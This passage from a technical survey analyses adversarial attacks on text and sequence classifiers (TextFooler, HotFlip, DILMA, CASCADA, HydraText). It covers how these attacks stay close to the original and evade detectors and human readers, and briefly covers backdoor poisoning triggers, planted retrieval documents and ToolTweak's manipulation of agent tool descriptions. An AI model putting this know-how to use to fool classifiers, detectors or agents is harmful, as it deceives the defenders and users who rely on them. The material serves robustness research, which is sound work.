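| Brittle-BERT | adds up to 12 trigger words at the start | 107.9 | 81.3% |
| IDEM | inserts a sentence of up to 12 words | 36.4 | 87.4% |
| EMPRA | inserts a generated sentence | 34.4 | 95.6% |

Brittle-BERT and IDEM have the same limit on added words, but perplexity is three times as high for Brittle-BERT because the words it adds don't form a sentence. The two attacks that insert whole sentences made the passages slightly more predictable than the originals.

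Text with lower perplexity isn't always more realistic. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), text by people had a GPT-2 perplexity of 23.69, while text that the language model Mistral-7B had rewritten to sound human scored 9.03. Altered text should therefore fall within the usual range for real data of the same kind, and a paper that reports only the perplexity of its altered texts doesn't show whether they do. *LBA* gives an average of 209 for its altered film-review sentences under the smallest query limit, against 304 for the best rival with the same success rate, but its results don't list the originals' perplexity. LBA also uses perplexity and grammar errors to choose among candidates during its search, so its good scores on both are partly a result of that selection.

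Perplexity also depends on the reference model, which tends to assign low perplexity to text it generated. *ToolTweak* (2025), an attack that rewrites the descriptions AI agents use to choose their tools, avoids this bias by measuring perplexity with GPT-2, which was not among the models it attacked. The rewritten descriptions still had a lower average perplexity than the human ones, but the two ranges overlapped almost completely. Perplexity and length together separated the two groups much better than perplexity alone.

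### Grammar errors

Researchers can also run a grammar checker on both versions and count the errors the attack added. Most studies use LanguageTool, a free program with thousands of hand-written rules for English. Morris and colleagues found that 50% of the texts altered by TextFooler had more errors than their originals, as did 32% of those altered by GeneticAttack, which also swaps synonyms.

The type of error can be more revealing than the number of errors. Across 3,115 altered texts, errors such as "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328, and uses of "a" before a plural rose from 20 to 294. People rarely make these mistakes, but they make many others. Mozes and colleagues counted an average of 10.8 errors per review before any attack, so only the increase is informative.

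An error count depends on the checker's rules and on the format of the text. LanguageTool works less well on all-lowercase datasets with spaces around the punctuation. It also can't detect a poor word choice that breaks no rule. For example, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical but would sound odd to most readers.

### Trained detectors

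Researchers can also train a detector to tell altered sequences from real ones, as in the study of bank models. They usually score it by ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen altered sequence gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. If two altered sequences score 0.9 and 0.4 and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the altered sequence scores higher in three of the four altered-real pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

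Fursov and colleagues (2020) attacked a small recurrent network (a GRU) on seven datasets and trained a GRU detector on 10,000 samples. They compared HotFlip with DILMA and with a simpler method that draws altered sequences from a language model without steering it towards sequences that fool the network.

| Attack | Four text datasets | Health records | Card transactions (age) | Card transactions (gender) |
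|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.96–0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DILMA, with sampling | 0.60–0.69 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Language-model samples | 0.59–0.60 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

On one set of film-review sentences, HotFlip made 1.04 edits on average and the language-model samples contained 1.96, yet the detector's AUC was 0.98 for HotFlip and 0.60 for the samples. On the question dataset, HotFlip often inserted the same words, "fear" and "origin", so the detector could do well just by looking for them. On one dataset in the separate 2021 study of bank models, two appended purchases were also far easier to detect than about 13 replacements.

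This shows how much a detector depends on its training data. A high AUC means that a defender who has already collected thousands of examples of an attack could recognise more of them, but the same detector might miss a different attack entirely.

### Why HotFlip became hard to detect

HotFlip's results were completely different a year later in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2021), where the attacks targeted RoBERTa, a much larger pretrained language model, on four text datasets.

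| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | After HotFlip | Detector AUC, HotFlip | After DILMA | Detector AUC, DILMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 95% | 94% | 0.43 | 82% | 0.81 |
| Requests to a digital assistant | 89% | 80% | 0.59 | 57% | 0.43 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 94% | 92% | 0.44 | 57% | 0.65 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 89% | 87% | 0.46 | 77% | 0.55 |

Fursov and colleagues explain that HotFlip made smaller, more careful changes. Another explanation is that HotFlip mostly failed, since it lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points on three of the datasets. On both sets of film reviews, its output had the same variety of word pairs as the originals to two decimal places, which suggests that it changed very little text.

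A detector cannot distinguish an unchanged text from its original. If an attack leaves 90% of its texts unchanged and the detector catches all the others, the AUC is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. The AUC can therefore be near 0.5 even when every altered text is easy to detect. The results on the assistant requests fit this explanation, since HotFlip lowered accuracy most there and was also easiest to detect. The values slightly below 0.5 are probably noise.

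The two studies also used different detectors. The first trained a GRU for five epochs, while the second trained an LSTM with pretrained word vectors for up to 50. This makes it hard to tell how much of the drop in AUC came from the stronger target. Computing the AUC only on sequences that fooled the model would remove much of this problem.

DILMA's result on the assistant requests is more impressive, because accuracy fell by 32 points while the detector did no better than guessing. But an altered request can look plausible and still mean something different. DILMA changed "i wanna play the movie" to "i wanna play the games", and since the model's task is to identify what the user wants, the correct label may have changed too.

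AUC can also score a simple rule, such as treating high perplexity as suspicious. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested this rule on documents planted to spoil the answers of a system that looks up information before it replies. With the same reference model throughout, the AUC was 0.548 and 0.760 on two general collections and 0.197 on financial texts. In about 80% of pairs of one planted and one real financial document, the rule ranked the real one as more suspicious. The planted financial documents had an average perplexity of 11.4, and the real ones 20.1. Reversing the rule would give an AUC of 0.803 on these texts, but a filter based on the reversed rule would reject the most smoothly written real documents.

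### Whether the measures match human suspicion

The study by Mozes and colleagues seems at first to support counting grammar errors as a measure of plausibility. The table shows how often each source of altered reviews added errors and how far the naturalness rating fell on a five-point scale. The ratings cover only texts that kept their original sentiment.

| Who replaced the words | Texts with added errors | Loss of naturalness, all texts | Loss, texts that fooled the model |
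|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 92.4% | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| TextFooler | 56.5% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Genetic | 37.1% | 0.32 | −0.16 |
| People | 34.7% | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| SememePSO | 22.4% | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The five sources rank in the same order in the first two columns. That agreement largely disappears among the texts that fooled the model, which are the ones that matter. BAE looks bad overall mainly because of its failed attempts, in which it replaced more than twice as large a share of the words as in its successful ones.

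In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial texts and 21.4% of the originals. They suspected 86.8% of the adversarial texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear. The grammar checker LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the adversarial texts, while readers who saw both versions said the attack had added errors to 40.6%.

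Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that grammar errors don't make readers more suspicious, because readers suspected 44.6% of the texts labeled "yes" for grammar and 73.0% of those labeled "no". But the questionnaire asked whether the text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" should mean that it has no errors. If the analysis reversed the answers, bad grammar did raise suspicion. The same reversal would explain two other odd results: readers apparently saw fewer errors in texts with more changes, and the attack with the most errors when readers saw only the altered texts added the fewest when they saw the originals too.

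Perplexity can also be a very poor measure of how noticeable a particular attack is. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) studies texts that an attacker slips into a model's training data so that the model later reacts to a hidden trigger, such as a writing style. Seven readers tried to pick out the planted film reviews from a mixture. Plain paraphrases and biblical rewrites lowered the average perplexity by similar amounts (267 and 271), but readers missed 94% of the paraphrases and only 36% of the biblical reviews. Biblical English can be fluent and still stand out among film reviews. The paraphrases had an attack success rate of only 11%, however, compared with almost 100% for the biblical style.

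The study concludes that automatic measures do not reliably match human judgement. Its figures for all ten attacks support perplexity slightly more than this conclusion suggests. Larger falls in perplexity went with more missed texts (a correlation of about 0.5), but ten attacks are too few to be sure.

Some recent papers use a language model's rating instead. *SentAttack* (2026), another attack on search systems, asks a model to rate fluency from 1 to 5, ignoring the content and whether the text might be an attack. This avoids some quirks of perplexity, but a biblical film review could still score 5. *Led to Mislead* (2026) combines perplexity with LanguageTool and a model trained to recognise well-formed sentences, and reports edit distance separately. All three of its naturalness measures assess the quality of the language, so such a review could also score well on them.

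Length also affects how easily human readers notice changes. A strange synonym is easy to see in short reviews like those that Dyrmishi and colleagues used. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review scientific papers, and asked people to pick the manipulated paper from a pair. Synonym replacements were hard to spot even though the readers knew that one paper contained them. With another type of attack, readers often sensed that something was wrong but had trouble finding the altered paragraph.

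## Building closeness into the attack

A measure of closeness limits an attack only if the search for adversarial sequences uses it. Researchers can reject every candidate beyond a maximum distance, add a distance penalty to the quantity the attack minimises, restrict which tokens can replace each original token, or generate many successful sequences and keep the one closest to the original.

| Method | Example | What it guarantees |
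|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | at most two edits | every sequence the attack accepts is within the limit |
| Penalty | minimise classifier score + λ × distance | no maximum distance |
| Restricted replacements | only the 50 nearest synonyms of each word | every new token is on the list, but any number of tokens can change |
| Closest success | keep the nearest of 100 candidates | no other success among those candidates is closer |

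A hard limit works with any measure. TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use*, a documentation page for a library of published attacks, lists edit distance as the constraint for DeepWordBug, which alters characters, and sentence similarity for CLARE. The limit guarantees closeness to the original only if the attack compares each candidate with the original, which BAE does not do.

Restricted lists keep each replacement similar to the word it replaces, but the attacker can still replace every word. Each list should also be based on the original word, because an attack that makes a new list after each replacement could change "good" to "fine" and then to "thin".

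Any attack can finish by picking the successful sequence closest to the original, but it can only choose from the candidates its search produced. In the *FraudBench* tests on loan records, for example, filtering the results of an unconstrained search left almost nothing usable.

### A random walk with two temperatures

The 2020 attacks by Fursov and colleagues on news headlines, card transactions and medical records penalize distance from the original during the search, then pick the closest sequence that succeeds. An encoder network turns a sequence x into a vector z, and a decoder network turns vectors back into sequences. The attacker changes z slightly, decodes the result and checks whether the new sequence fools a substitute classifier, because the attacker has no access to the real target.

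The simplest version adds random noise to the original vector each time. A second version uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that starts each step from its current position and accepts or rejects the new point by chance. The probability of accepting it is

α = exp(−w/σ_wer − s/σ_class),

where w is the WER between the two sequences, and s is 0 if the candidate changes the predicted label and 1 if it doesn't. The paper writes −1 + c₀ − c in place of −s, where c₀ is the original label and c the new one. That gives the right values if the original label is 1 and the other label is 0. With the labels the other way round, it would penalise success, so the formula only makes sense if the class under attack always counts as 1.

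The two temperatures, σ_wer and σ_class, set how strict each term is, with lower values being stricter. Suppose w is a plain edit count, σ_wer is 2 and σ_class is 0.5. A candidate two edits away has a 37% chance of acceptance if it changes the label and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Lowering σ_wer to 1 reduces these chances to 14% and 2%. The ratio σ_wer/σ_class is the number of edits that a label change makes up for. At the original settings it is 4, so a successful candidate five edits away is as acceptable as an unsuccessful one that is one edit away.

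Fursov and colleagues describe w as the distance from the initial sequence, but their printed algorithm measures it from the walk's previous position. That rule favours short steps but doesn't keep the walk near the original, so it could still drift far away. The final selection, however, uses the distance from the original, x. Among the 100 candidates, the attack finds those that fool the substitute and returns the one with the lowest WER from x. If none does, it returns the candidate with the lowest classifier score.

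The closest successful sequence often only just fools the substitute model, so it is probably less likely to fool the real target than a sequence with a few more edits.

*Unmasking Vulnerabilities* lists two later attacks of this family, from 2023 and 2024. The second adds a stage that reduces the number of modifications.

### Why edit distance has no gradient

The random walk is slow because it must decode a sequence and compute its WER at every step. CASCADA, another attack in the same paper, uses gradient descent to find a vector z that minimises

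C(z) + λ × WER_deep(z, z₀).

C(z) is the substitute classifier's score for the original class, from 0 to 1, and z₀ is the vector of the original sequence. WER_deep is a neural network's estimate of the normalised WER between the two decoded sequences. The weight λ sets the trade-off. With λ = 1, one extra edit in a ten-token sequence adds 0.1 to the total, so the edit lowers the total only if it reduces C(z) by more than 0.1.

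CASCADA needs to estimate the edit distance because gradient descent relies on how the distance changes when z changes slightly, and the true edit distance usually doesn't change at all. Suppose the original history is (grocery, fuel, cinema). After a tiny change in z, the decoder almost always produces the same three purchases, so the distance stays at 0. If z moves far enough, "fuel" becomes "taxi" and the distance jumps to 1. The slope is zero on either side of the jump and undefined at the jump, so it can't be used to find a direction that keeps the sequence close.

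### A network that imitates edit distance

Moon, Neves and Carvalho (2018), in *Zeroshot Multimodal Named Entity Disambiguation for Noisy Social Media Posts*, introduced a network called Deep Levenshtein to match misspelled names in Snapchat captions, such as "juuustin", with entries in a database. It reads each string in both directions and produces a vector M. Training adjusts the network until

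½(cos(M(x), M(y)) + 1) ≈ sim(x, y).

The left side rescales the cosine from a range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1. The right side is the similarity the network has to learn. *Neural text normalization leveraging similarities of strings and sounds* (Kawamura, Aoki and colleagues, 2020) defines this similarity as 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer sequence. The paper used the network to help correct spelling in tweets. If one of five tokens differs, the similarity is 0.8 and the cosine should be 0.6.

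For CASCADA, Fursov and colleagues switched from characters to tokens. To create pairs of similar sequences, they corrupted about two million sequences by swapping, deleting, replacing or inserting tokens. They also added pairs from the training data to include large distances in the network's training. The exact algorithm computes the correct distance for every pair, so the pairs need no manual labels.

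The printed formula makes the network's output a similarity, because it gives 1 for two identical sequences (the cosine of a vector with itself), when their distance is 0. If CASCADA minimised this output directly, it would push the adversarial sequence away from the original. The attack presumably uses 1 minus the output, and either the paper omits that step or the formula is a misprint.

On the card data for predicting gender, the network's estimates were off by 0.15 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. These histories average about ten tokens, so that is an error of about 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 edits. The network could estimate that a sequence one edit from the original is unchanged, or that it is two to three edits away. The average error was 0.14 on the age data, 0.18 on medical records and 0.20 on news. For comparison, always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.25 if the true similarities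 were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Part of the error in the original design may come from the formula itself. Three sequences with no tokens in common should all have similarity 0, which requires a cosine of −1 for every pair. But if two vectors both point opposite to a third, they point in the same direction, so the network would give those two sequences a similarity of 1. With eleven such sequences, the average predicted similarity can't be lower than 0.45, though the correct value is 0. Fursov and colleagues let each vector also depend on the other sequence in the pair, which removes this restriction. The change barely reduced the error on the gender data, which was 0.16 with the original design.

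*Deep Squared Euclidean Approximation to the Levenshtein Distance for DNA Storage* (2022) states that no learned vectors can reproduce edit distance exactly for arbitrary sequences if comparing two vectors takes only linear time. An exact network would also compute edit distance much faster than any known algorithm.

An average error also understates the problem for an attack, because gradient descent minimises a total that includes the estimated distance and so is biased towards points where the network underestimates it. In effect, it can find adversarial examples against the distance network as well as the classifier. It is therefore worth computing the exact WER at the end, as CASCADA does when it picks the closest successful example.

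Even with that check, the penalty sets no upper limit on the distance. CASCADA changed only one word in "nokia plots enterprise move", producing "nokia steers enterprise move", but it replaced four of the five words in "tunisian president ben ali reelected", producing "bayern hat toshiba got reelected". It is also hard to choose weights and temperatures that give a particular distance. Fursov and colleagues tuned their attacks to make roughly equal changes on average, yet on the gender data the mean normalised WER was 0.20 for CASCADA and 0.71 for the MCMC walk.

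An attacker who can only add transactions can pass that restriction to the decoder as an extra input. But the decoder has only learned to follow such restrictions from examples, so a separate check is still needed to guarantee that the output keeps every original purchase.

### Why DILMA aims for a distance of 1

DILMA, the language-model attack described in the previous section, changes the generator instead of the vector. The language model gives a probability to every token at every position, and the attack samples a new sequence from these probabilities. It then adjusts the model's last layers by gradient descent and samples again. Sampling has no gradient either, so the attack uses the sampled tokens to compute the loss and the smooth probabilities to compute the slope. The loss is

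L = β(1 − DL(x′, x))² − log(1 − C_y(x′)).

C_y is the probability that a substitute classifier gives to the correct class y. The second term falls from 2.30 when this probability is 0.9 to 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.1, so it pushes the classifier away from the correct answer.

DL is the learned edit distance, which this time estimates the edit count. Its design follows *Convolutional Embedding for Edit Distance*, in which Dai, Yan and colleagues (2020) trained a network to map strings to vectors whose straight-line distance approximates the strings' edit distance. In the 2021 version of DILMA, Fursov and colleagues join the two sequences' vectors with measures of how they differ, and a final layer predicts the WER. They again trained it on about two million pairs.

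The first term is smallest when DL is 1. An unchanged sequence, with a distance of 0, can't fool the classifier, so one edit is the smallest change that could succeed. The penalty is β for no edits, 0 for one, β for two, 4β for three and 9β for four, so each edit after the first adds more than the one before.

The weight β determines whether the attack selects a close candidate that fails or a more distant one that succeeds. Suppose one candidate has a single edit and C_y = 0.6, which doesn't fool a two-class model, and another has three edits and C_y = 0.05, which does. With β = 1, their losses are 0.92 and 4.05, so the attack selects the failed candidate. With β = 0.1, the losses are 0.92 and 0.45, so it selects the successful one.

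Fursov and colleagues also ran DILMA without the distance term. Removing it changed the target's accuracy after the attack by at most four percentage points on any of the four datasets, and hardly changed a score that combines success with distance. Both versions ended by choosing the successful adversarial sequence with the lowest WER, which is probably the main reason they made few edits.

### Compromises that a penalty misses

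A penalty can also miss the closest successful sequence even when the distance is exact and the search is perfect. Suppose the table's second column gives the lowest classifier score an attacker can reach with each number of edits, and a score below 0.5 changes the label. The other columns give score + λ × edits.

| Edits | Lowest score | Total, λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
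| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1.25 |

The closest successful sequence has two edits, but no value of λ selects it, because it beats the three-edit sequence only when λ > 0.40 and the unchanged sequence only when λ < 0.225. The attack instead selects the three-edit sequence when λ is below about 0.28 and the unchanged sequence when λ is above that. A hard limit of two edits selects the right sequence because it excludes the three-edit one, and the two-edit sequence has the lowest score of those that remain.

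Jakob and Blume (2014) explain this geometrically in *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum*. A compromise is Pareto optimal if no alternative improves one goal without worsening the other. All four rows qualify, since every extra edit lowers the score. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line across the plot until it touches the outermost point, and the weights set the line's slope. The line from the unchanged sequence to the three-edit one passes below the other two points, so they are not on the lower edge of the convex hull and no sliding line can touch them first.

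A hard limit on distance works whatever the shape of the trade-off curve. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) notes that varying the limit can trace every Pareto-optimal compromise, including those a weighted sum misses. According to Jakob and Blume, experts also usually find limits easier to choose than weights. A fraud analyst, for example, can judge whether two extra purchases are plausible but has no obvious way to interpret a weight of λ = 0.3.

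Minimizing DILMA's loss would find the two-edit sequence in this example for any β between about 0.18 and 1.01, because squaring the distance and taking the logarithm of the score change the shape of the plot. With other scores, such as 0.55, 0.49 and 0.05 for one, two and three edits, minimizing DILMA's loss would also miss the two-edit success.

The penalty sometimes works better because real searches are imperfect. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) points out that a weighted sum can still reach the missing compromises if the search settles for a local optimum. CASCADA also keeps intermediate candidates, so it might find the two-edit sequence and select it at the end, though this isn't guaranteed.

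Hard limits also have drawbacks. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) explains that a limit can be so strict that no solution exists, or so loose that it has no effect. A limit can also allow unnecessary edits. If two and three edits gave the same score, an attack with a limit of three could return either, so it should break ties in favour of the closer sequence. Finally, a limit guarantees that the result is close enough, but an attack that tries only a small share of the permitted sequences may still miss one that succeeds.

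### Attacks of 2025 and 2026

Several recent attacks on text combine restricted lists, hard limits and a preference for the most similar candidate. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, assume an attacker who sees only the model's final label. Their attack first looks for a small group of words that keeps the label stable as long as it stays intact, such as "great" and "character" in a line from a film review. It replaces these with nearby words from the synonym-adjusted vectors that TextFooler uses, and picks the version most similar to the original. It skips any version whose perturbation rate, the share of words changed, exceeds

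h = min(h_max, h_base + B/L),

where B is the number of queries left and L is the text's length in words. This limit tightens as the attack uses up its queries, but often only near the end. If h_base were 0.1 and h_max 0.3, a 20-word text would have a limit of 30% until fewer than four queries remained. For a 200-word text, it would start to tighten with 40 left. In either case, the guarantee is h_max.

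Other attacks, such as the one by Sharma and colleagues, add a language model as a final judge of meaning.

Liang and colleagues describe rival label-only attacks, such as TextHoaxer and HyGloadAttack, that reverse the usual direction. They start with a heavily altered text that already changes the model's label, then move it closer to the original. In effect, they minimise the distance d(x, x′) while keeping f(x′) ≠ f(x). They can stop at any time with a successful adversarial text, but how close it is to the original depends on how many queries they have made.

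In the tests in *LBA*, HQA-Attack, which also starts from a heavily altered text and restores original words, changed 20.5% of words on one dataset under the smallest query limit and 13.7% under the largest. TextFooler starts from the original text instead. With more queries, its success rate in one test rose from 26% to 96%, while the share of words it changed rose only from 11.5% to 13.6%.

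## What happens to success when the constraint is tightened

Tightening a closeness constraint leaves the attacker fewer sequences to choose from, so it can't raise the success rate of a perfect attack. How far that rate falls depends on how close each input is to a sequence that the model gets wrong. The success rate of a real attack also depends on how well it searches.

### The success–distance curve

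Take an input x that the model f classifies correctly, and let r(x) be the distance to the nearest sequence that changes the prediction:

r(x) = min{ d(x, x′) : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }.

An exhaustive attack, which tries every sequence within distance ε, succeeds on x exactly when r(x) ≤ ε. For N correctly classified inputs, its success rate is therefore

S(ε) = (number of inputs with r(x) ≤ ε) / N.

Raising ε can add inputs to this count but never remove any, so the success curve never falls. If the constraint is instead a minimum similarity, success never rises as the minimum increases.

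Here are the distances, in edits, from each of ten inputs to the nearest successful sequence and to the sequence that an imperfect search finds.

| Input | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest success | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Found by the search | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | none | 9 | none |

Counting the inputs within each limit gives two curves.

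| Largest distance allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive attack | 20% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Imperfect search | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 70% |

The exhaustive curve jumps from 20% to 50% between one edit and two, so two papers could report very different success rates for the same model because their limits differ by a single edit. The curves of two models can also cross. If the nearest successful change to every input were three edits away for another model, the success rate against it would be 0% at a limit of two edits and 100% at a limit of three, so it would look more robust than the model in the table at the first limit and less robust at the second.

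An imperfect search can't do better than an exhaustive one, because any successful sequence it finds is at least as far from the original as the nearest one. Its success rate is therefore only a lower bound on how vulnerable the model is. An upper bound requires a proof that no sequence within the distance limit changes the prediction.

The lower curve comes from one unlimited run, with the results sorted by distance afterwards. Running the search again at each limit may find more successful attacks, since a limit of two edits would keep it from stopping at a three-edit attack on input B. But each run takes a different path, so success can sometimes fall as the limit is loosened, as it did in the bank study's spending test.

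At large distances, the curve stops measuring the model's errors, because the edits may also have changed the correct label.

### How far real searches fall short

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) points out that a text of W words with T possible substitutes for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. For 20 words with ten substitutes each, that is about 7 × 10^20. Only 19,200 of those versions replace one or two words, so a limit of two replacements makes an exhaustive attack much more practical.

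To separate the effect of the search from that of the constraint, Yoo and colleagues ran several search methods on the same sets of permitted texts. In one set, substitutes came from synonym-adjusted word vectors, and both the words and the whole text had to meet a similarity minimum of 0.9. In the other two, substitutes came from WordNet and HowNet respectively, and the 0.9 minimum applied only to the whole text. HowNet is a database that breaks words into basic units of meaning. The table gives percentage success rates against BERT. Beam search keeps the eight most promising texts at each step, and particle swarm search develops 60 texts in parallel.

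| Search method | Yelp reviews: vectors | WordNet | HowNet | Film sentences: vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, most important words first | 33.7 | 54.3 | 91.9 | 17.0 | 54.0 | 53.6 |
| Beam search | 42.7 | 67.3 | 95.6 | 21.8 | 65.8 | 81.2 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2 | 74.9 | 96.6 | 21.8 | 65.4 | 82.4 |

Switching from the vectors to HowNet raises attack success by 37 to 61 percentage points, while switching from the greedy search to the particle swarm raises it by 5 to 29. The constraint usually matters more, but a weak search can still make measured success much lower than the constraint allows.

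How closely different searches agree gives some idea of how many successful attacks they miss. On film-review sentences with the vectors, beam search, the particle swarm and a genetic algorithm all reached 21.8% success, so the true figure is probably not much higher. On the longer Yelp reviews, the particle swarm was still 4.5 points ahead of beam search but used nearly four times as many queries, and a better search might well find more.

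A weak search also overstates the distance an attack requires. Among Yelp reviews that every method successfully attacked with the vectors, the greedy search changed 6.85% of the words on average, while beam search changed only 3.20%. A curve drawn from the greedy results would therefore about double the number of edits an attacker appears to need.

Limiting an attack's search can make a defence look better than it is. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested a search-engine model before and after training it to resist manipulated texts. The training seemed to reduce attack success much more when the attack used 8 beams and at most 128 steps than when it used 16 beams and at most 512 steps.

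The average distance of successful attacks is also hard to interpret without the curve. In the ten-input example, the exhaustive attack's successes average 1.6 edits at a limit of two and 2.8 at a limit of six. The search is equally good at both limits, but the looser one adds harder inputs to the average. For this reason, *LBA* leaves attacks with much lower success rates out of its comparison of text quality. Yoo and colleagues go further and compare only texts that every method attacked successfully.

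With 100 queries per text, the label-only attack by Liang and colleagues beat its rival LimeAttack on both measures in one set of results on Yelp reviews, with a success rate of 12.9% and 1.6% of words changed, compared with 11.1% and 2.3%. On film-review sentences it succeeded more often (51.5% against 48.8%) but changed more words (6.0% against 5.1%), so those results don't show which attack would succeed more often under the same limit on changed words.

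### Keeping several compromises at once

Most attacks stop searching at the first altered text that fools the model, which may not be the one closest to the original. HydraText, introduced in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021), keeps searching for closer ones. It compares altered texts on how well they fool the model and how few words they replace, and uses sentence similarity to break ties. It discards a text if another is at least as good on both goals and better on one, so it keeps at most one text for each number of replaced words.

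At each step, it picks one of these texts at random and makes three new versions: one with another word replaced, one with an original word restored, and one with a different substitute for a word it has already replaced. It then updates the collection.

HydraText scores how well a text fools the model as 1 minus the probability of the correct label, but sets the score to 1 once the label changes. In the earlier example of a compromise that no penalty weight could select, the lowest classifier scores for zero to three edits were 0.90, 0.80, 0.45 and 0.05. HydraText would turn these into 0.10, 0.20, 1 and 1. The two-edit text dominates the three-edit text because it gets the same score with fewer edits, so the search keeps it.

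Liu and colleagues prove that the collection never contains more than one successful text. The attack can therefore return that text without weighing success against distance. The other texts have fewer replacements but don't yet succeed. They are useful because one more replacement might turn one of them into a successful text that is closer to the original.

Against BERT on film-review sentences, HydraText succeeded on 86.1% of inputs and changed 10.8% of the words. TextFooler succeeded on 78.6% and changed 14.7%, but it used a different list of substitutes. A particle swarm attack that used the same kind of list as HydraText is a fairer comparison. It succeeded on 84.6% and changed 11.2% of the words, so HydraText's gain is small on both measures. Average sentence similarity differed more, at 0.615 for the particle swarm attack and 0.702 for HydraText, but HydraText uses the same similarity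 score in its search.

The paper states that HydraText changed the smallest share of words in every test, but its results contain an exception. Against a convolutional network on the same sentences, a genetic algorithm changed 11.16% of the words and HydraText changed 11.31%. However, the genetic algorithm succeeded on only 62% of inputs, compared with 87% for HydraText, so its average included fewer hard inputs.

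### TextFooler with stricter limits

In the best-known test of a tighter constraint, Morris and colleagues divide constraints on altered text into four types. Semantic constraints require the text to keep its original meaning, grammatical constraints forbid new errors, overlap constraints limit the number of changed characters, and non-suspicion constraints require that readers not suspect the text was altered.

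An attacker may need to meet only some constraints. For example, someone trying to get past a plagiarism checker needs grammatical text, while someone who relies on misspellings needs a limit on edit distance. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the correct label, but changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning and could still change the correct label for a classifier that separates modern from Shakespearean English.

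Morris and colleagues then checked whether two attacks met their own stated constraints. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 successful texts and asked ten people per text whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They asked about meaning rather than similarity because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both well below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4 ("agree").

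In another test, people saw original and altered film-review sentences and judged which ones a computer had altered. For TextFooler, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They mistook 43% of the altered sentences for originals.

The researchers next built TFAdjusted, which uses TextFooler's search but stricter limits. To set the limit for single words, they asked people whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and compared the answers with the cosine similarity of the words' vectors. So they raised the minimum similarity from 0.5 to 0.9. For whole texts, they generated examples at five similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, where people on average agreed that the meaning was the same. They also rejected any change in which LanguageTool detected a new error.

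The table shows attack success rates against BERT, in percent, and how they changed when the researchers removed one of the three new constraints. SNLI and MNLI are collections of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Constraints | IMDB | Yelp | Film sentences | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original limits | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
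| All three new constraints | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Without the grammar check | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| Without the sentence threshold | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| Without the word threshold | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |

(The paper gives 14.3 instead of 14.8 for MNLI where it compares the constraints.)

Tightening the constraint reduced attack success by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset, but it improved the altered texts. Their average rating for meaning rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB, from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp and from 3.37 to 4.18 on film-review sentences, and people's accuracy in spotting altered sentences dropped to 58.8%.

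The word threshold had by far the largest effect. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeded slightly more often than the original TextFooler, even with the sentence threshold of 0.98 and the grammar check. A strict limit on whole-text similarity therefore does little by itself to reduce this attack's success on long reviews, where replacing one word barely changes the sentence embedding.

The grammar check made almost no difference in these results after the other two limits had excluded most of the bad replacements. It would probably have had a larger effect without them, since half of the original TextFooler's texts contained added errors.

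Morris and colleagues also compared the searches of TextFooler and GeneticAttack under the same constraints, on film-review sentences.

| Constraints | TextFooler's search | GeneticAttack's search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original limits | 91.1% | 95.0% |
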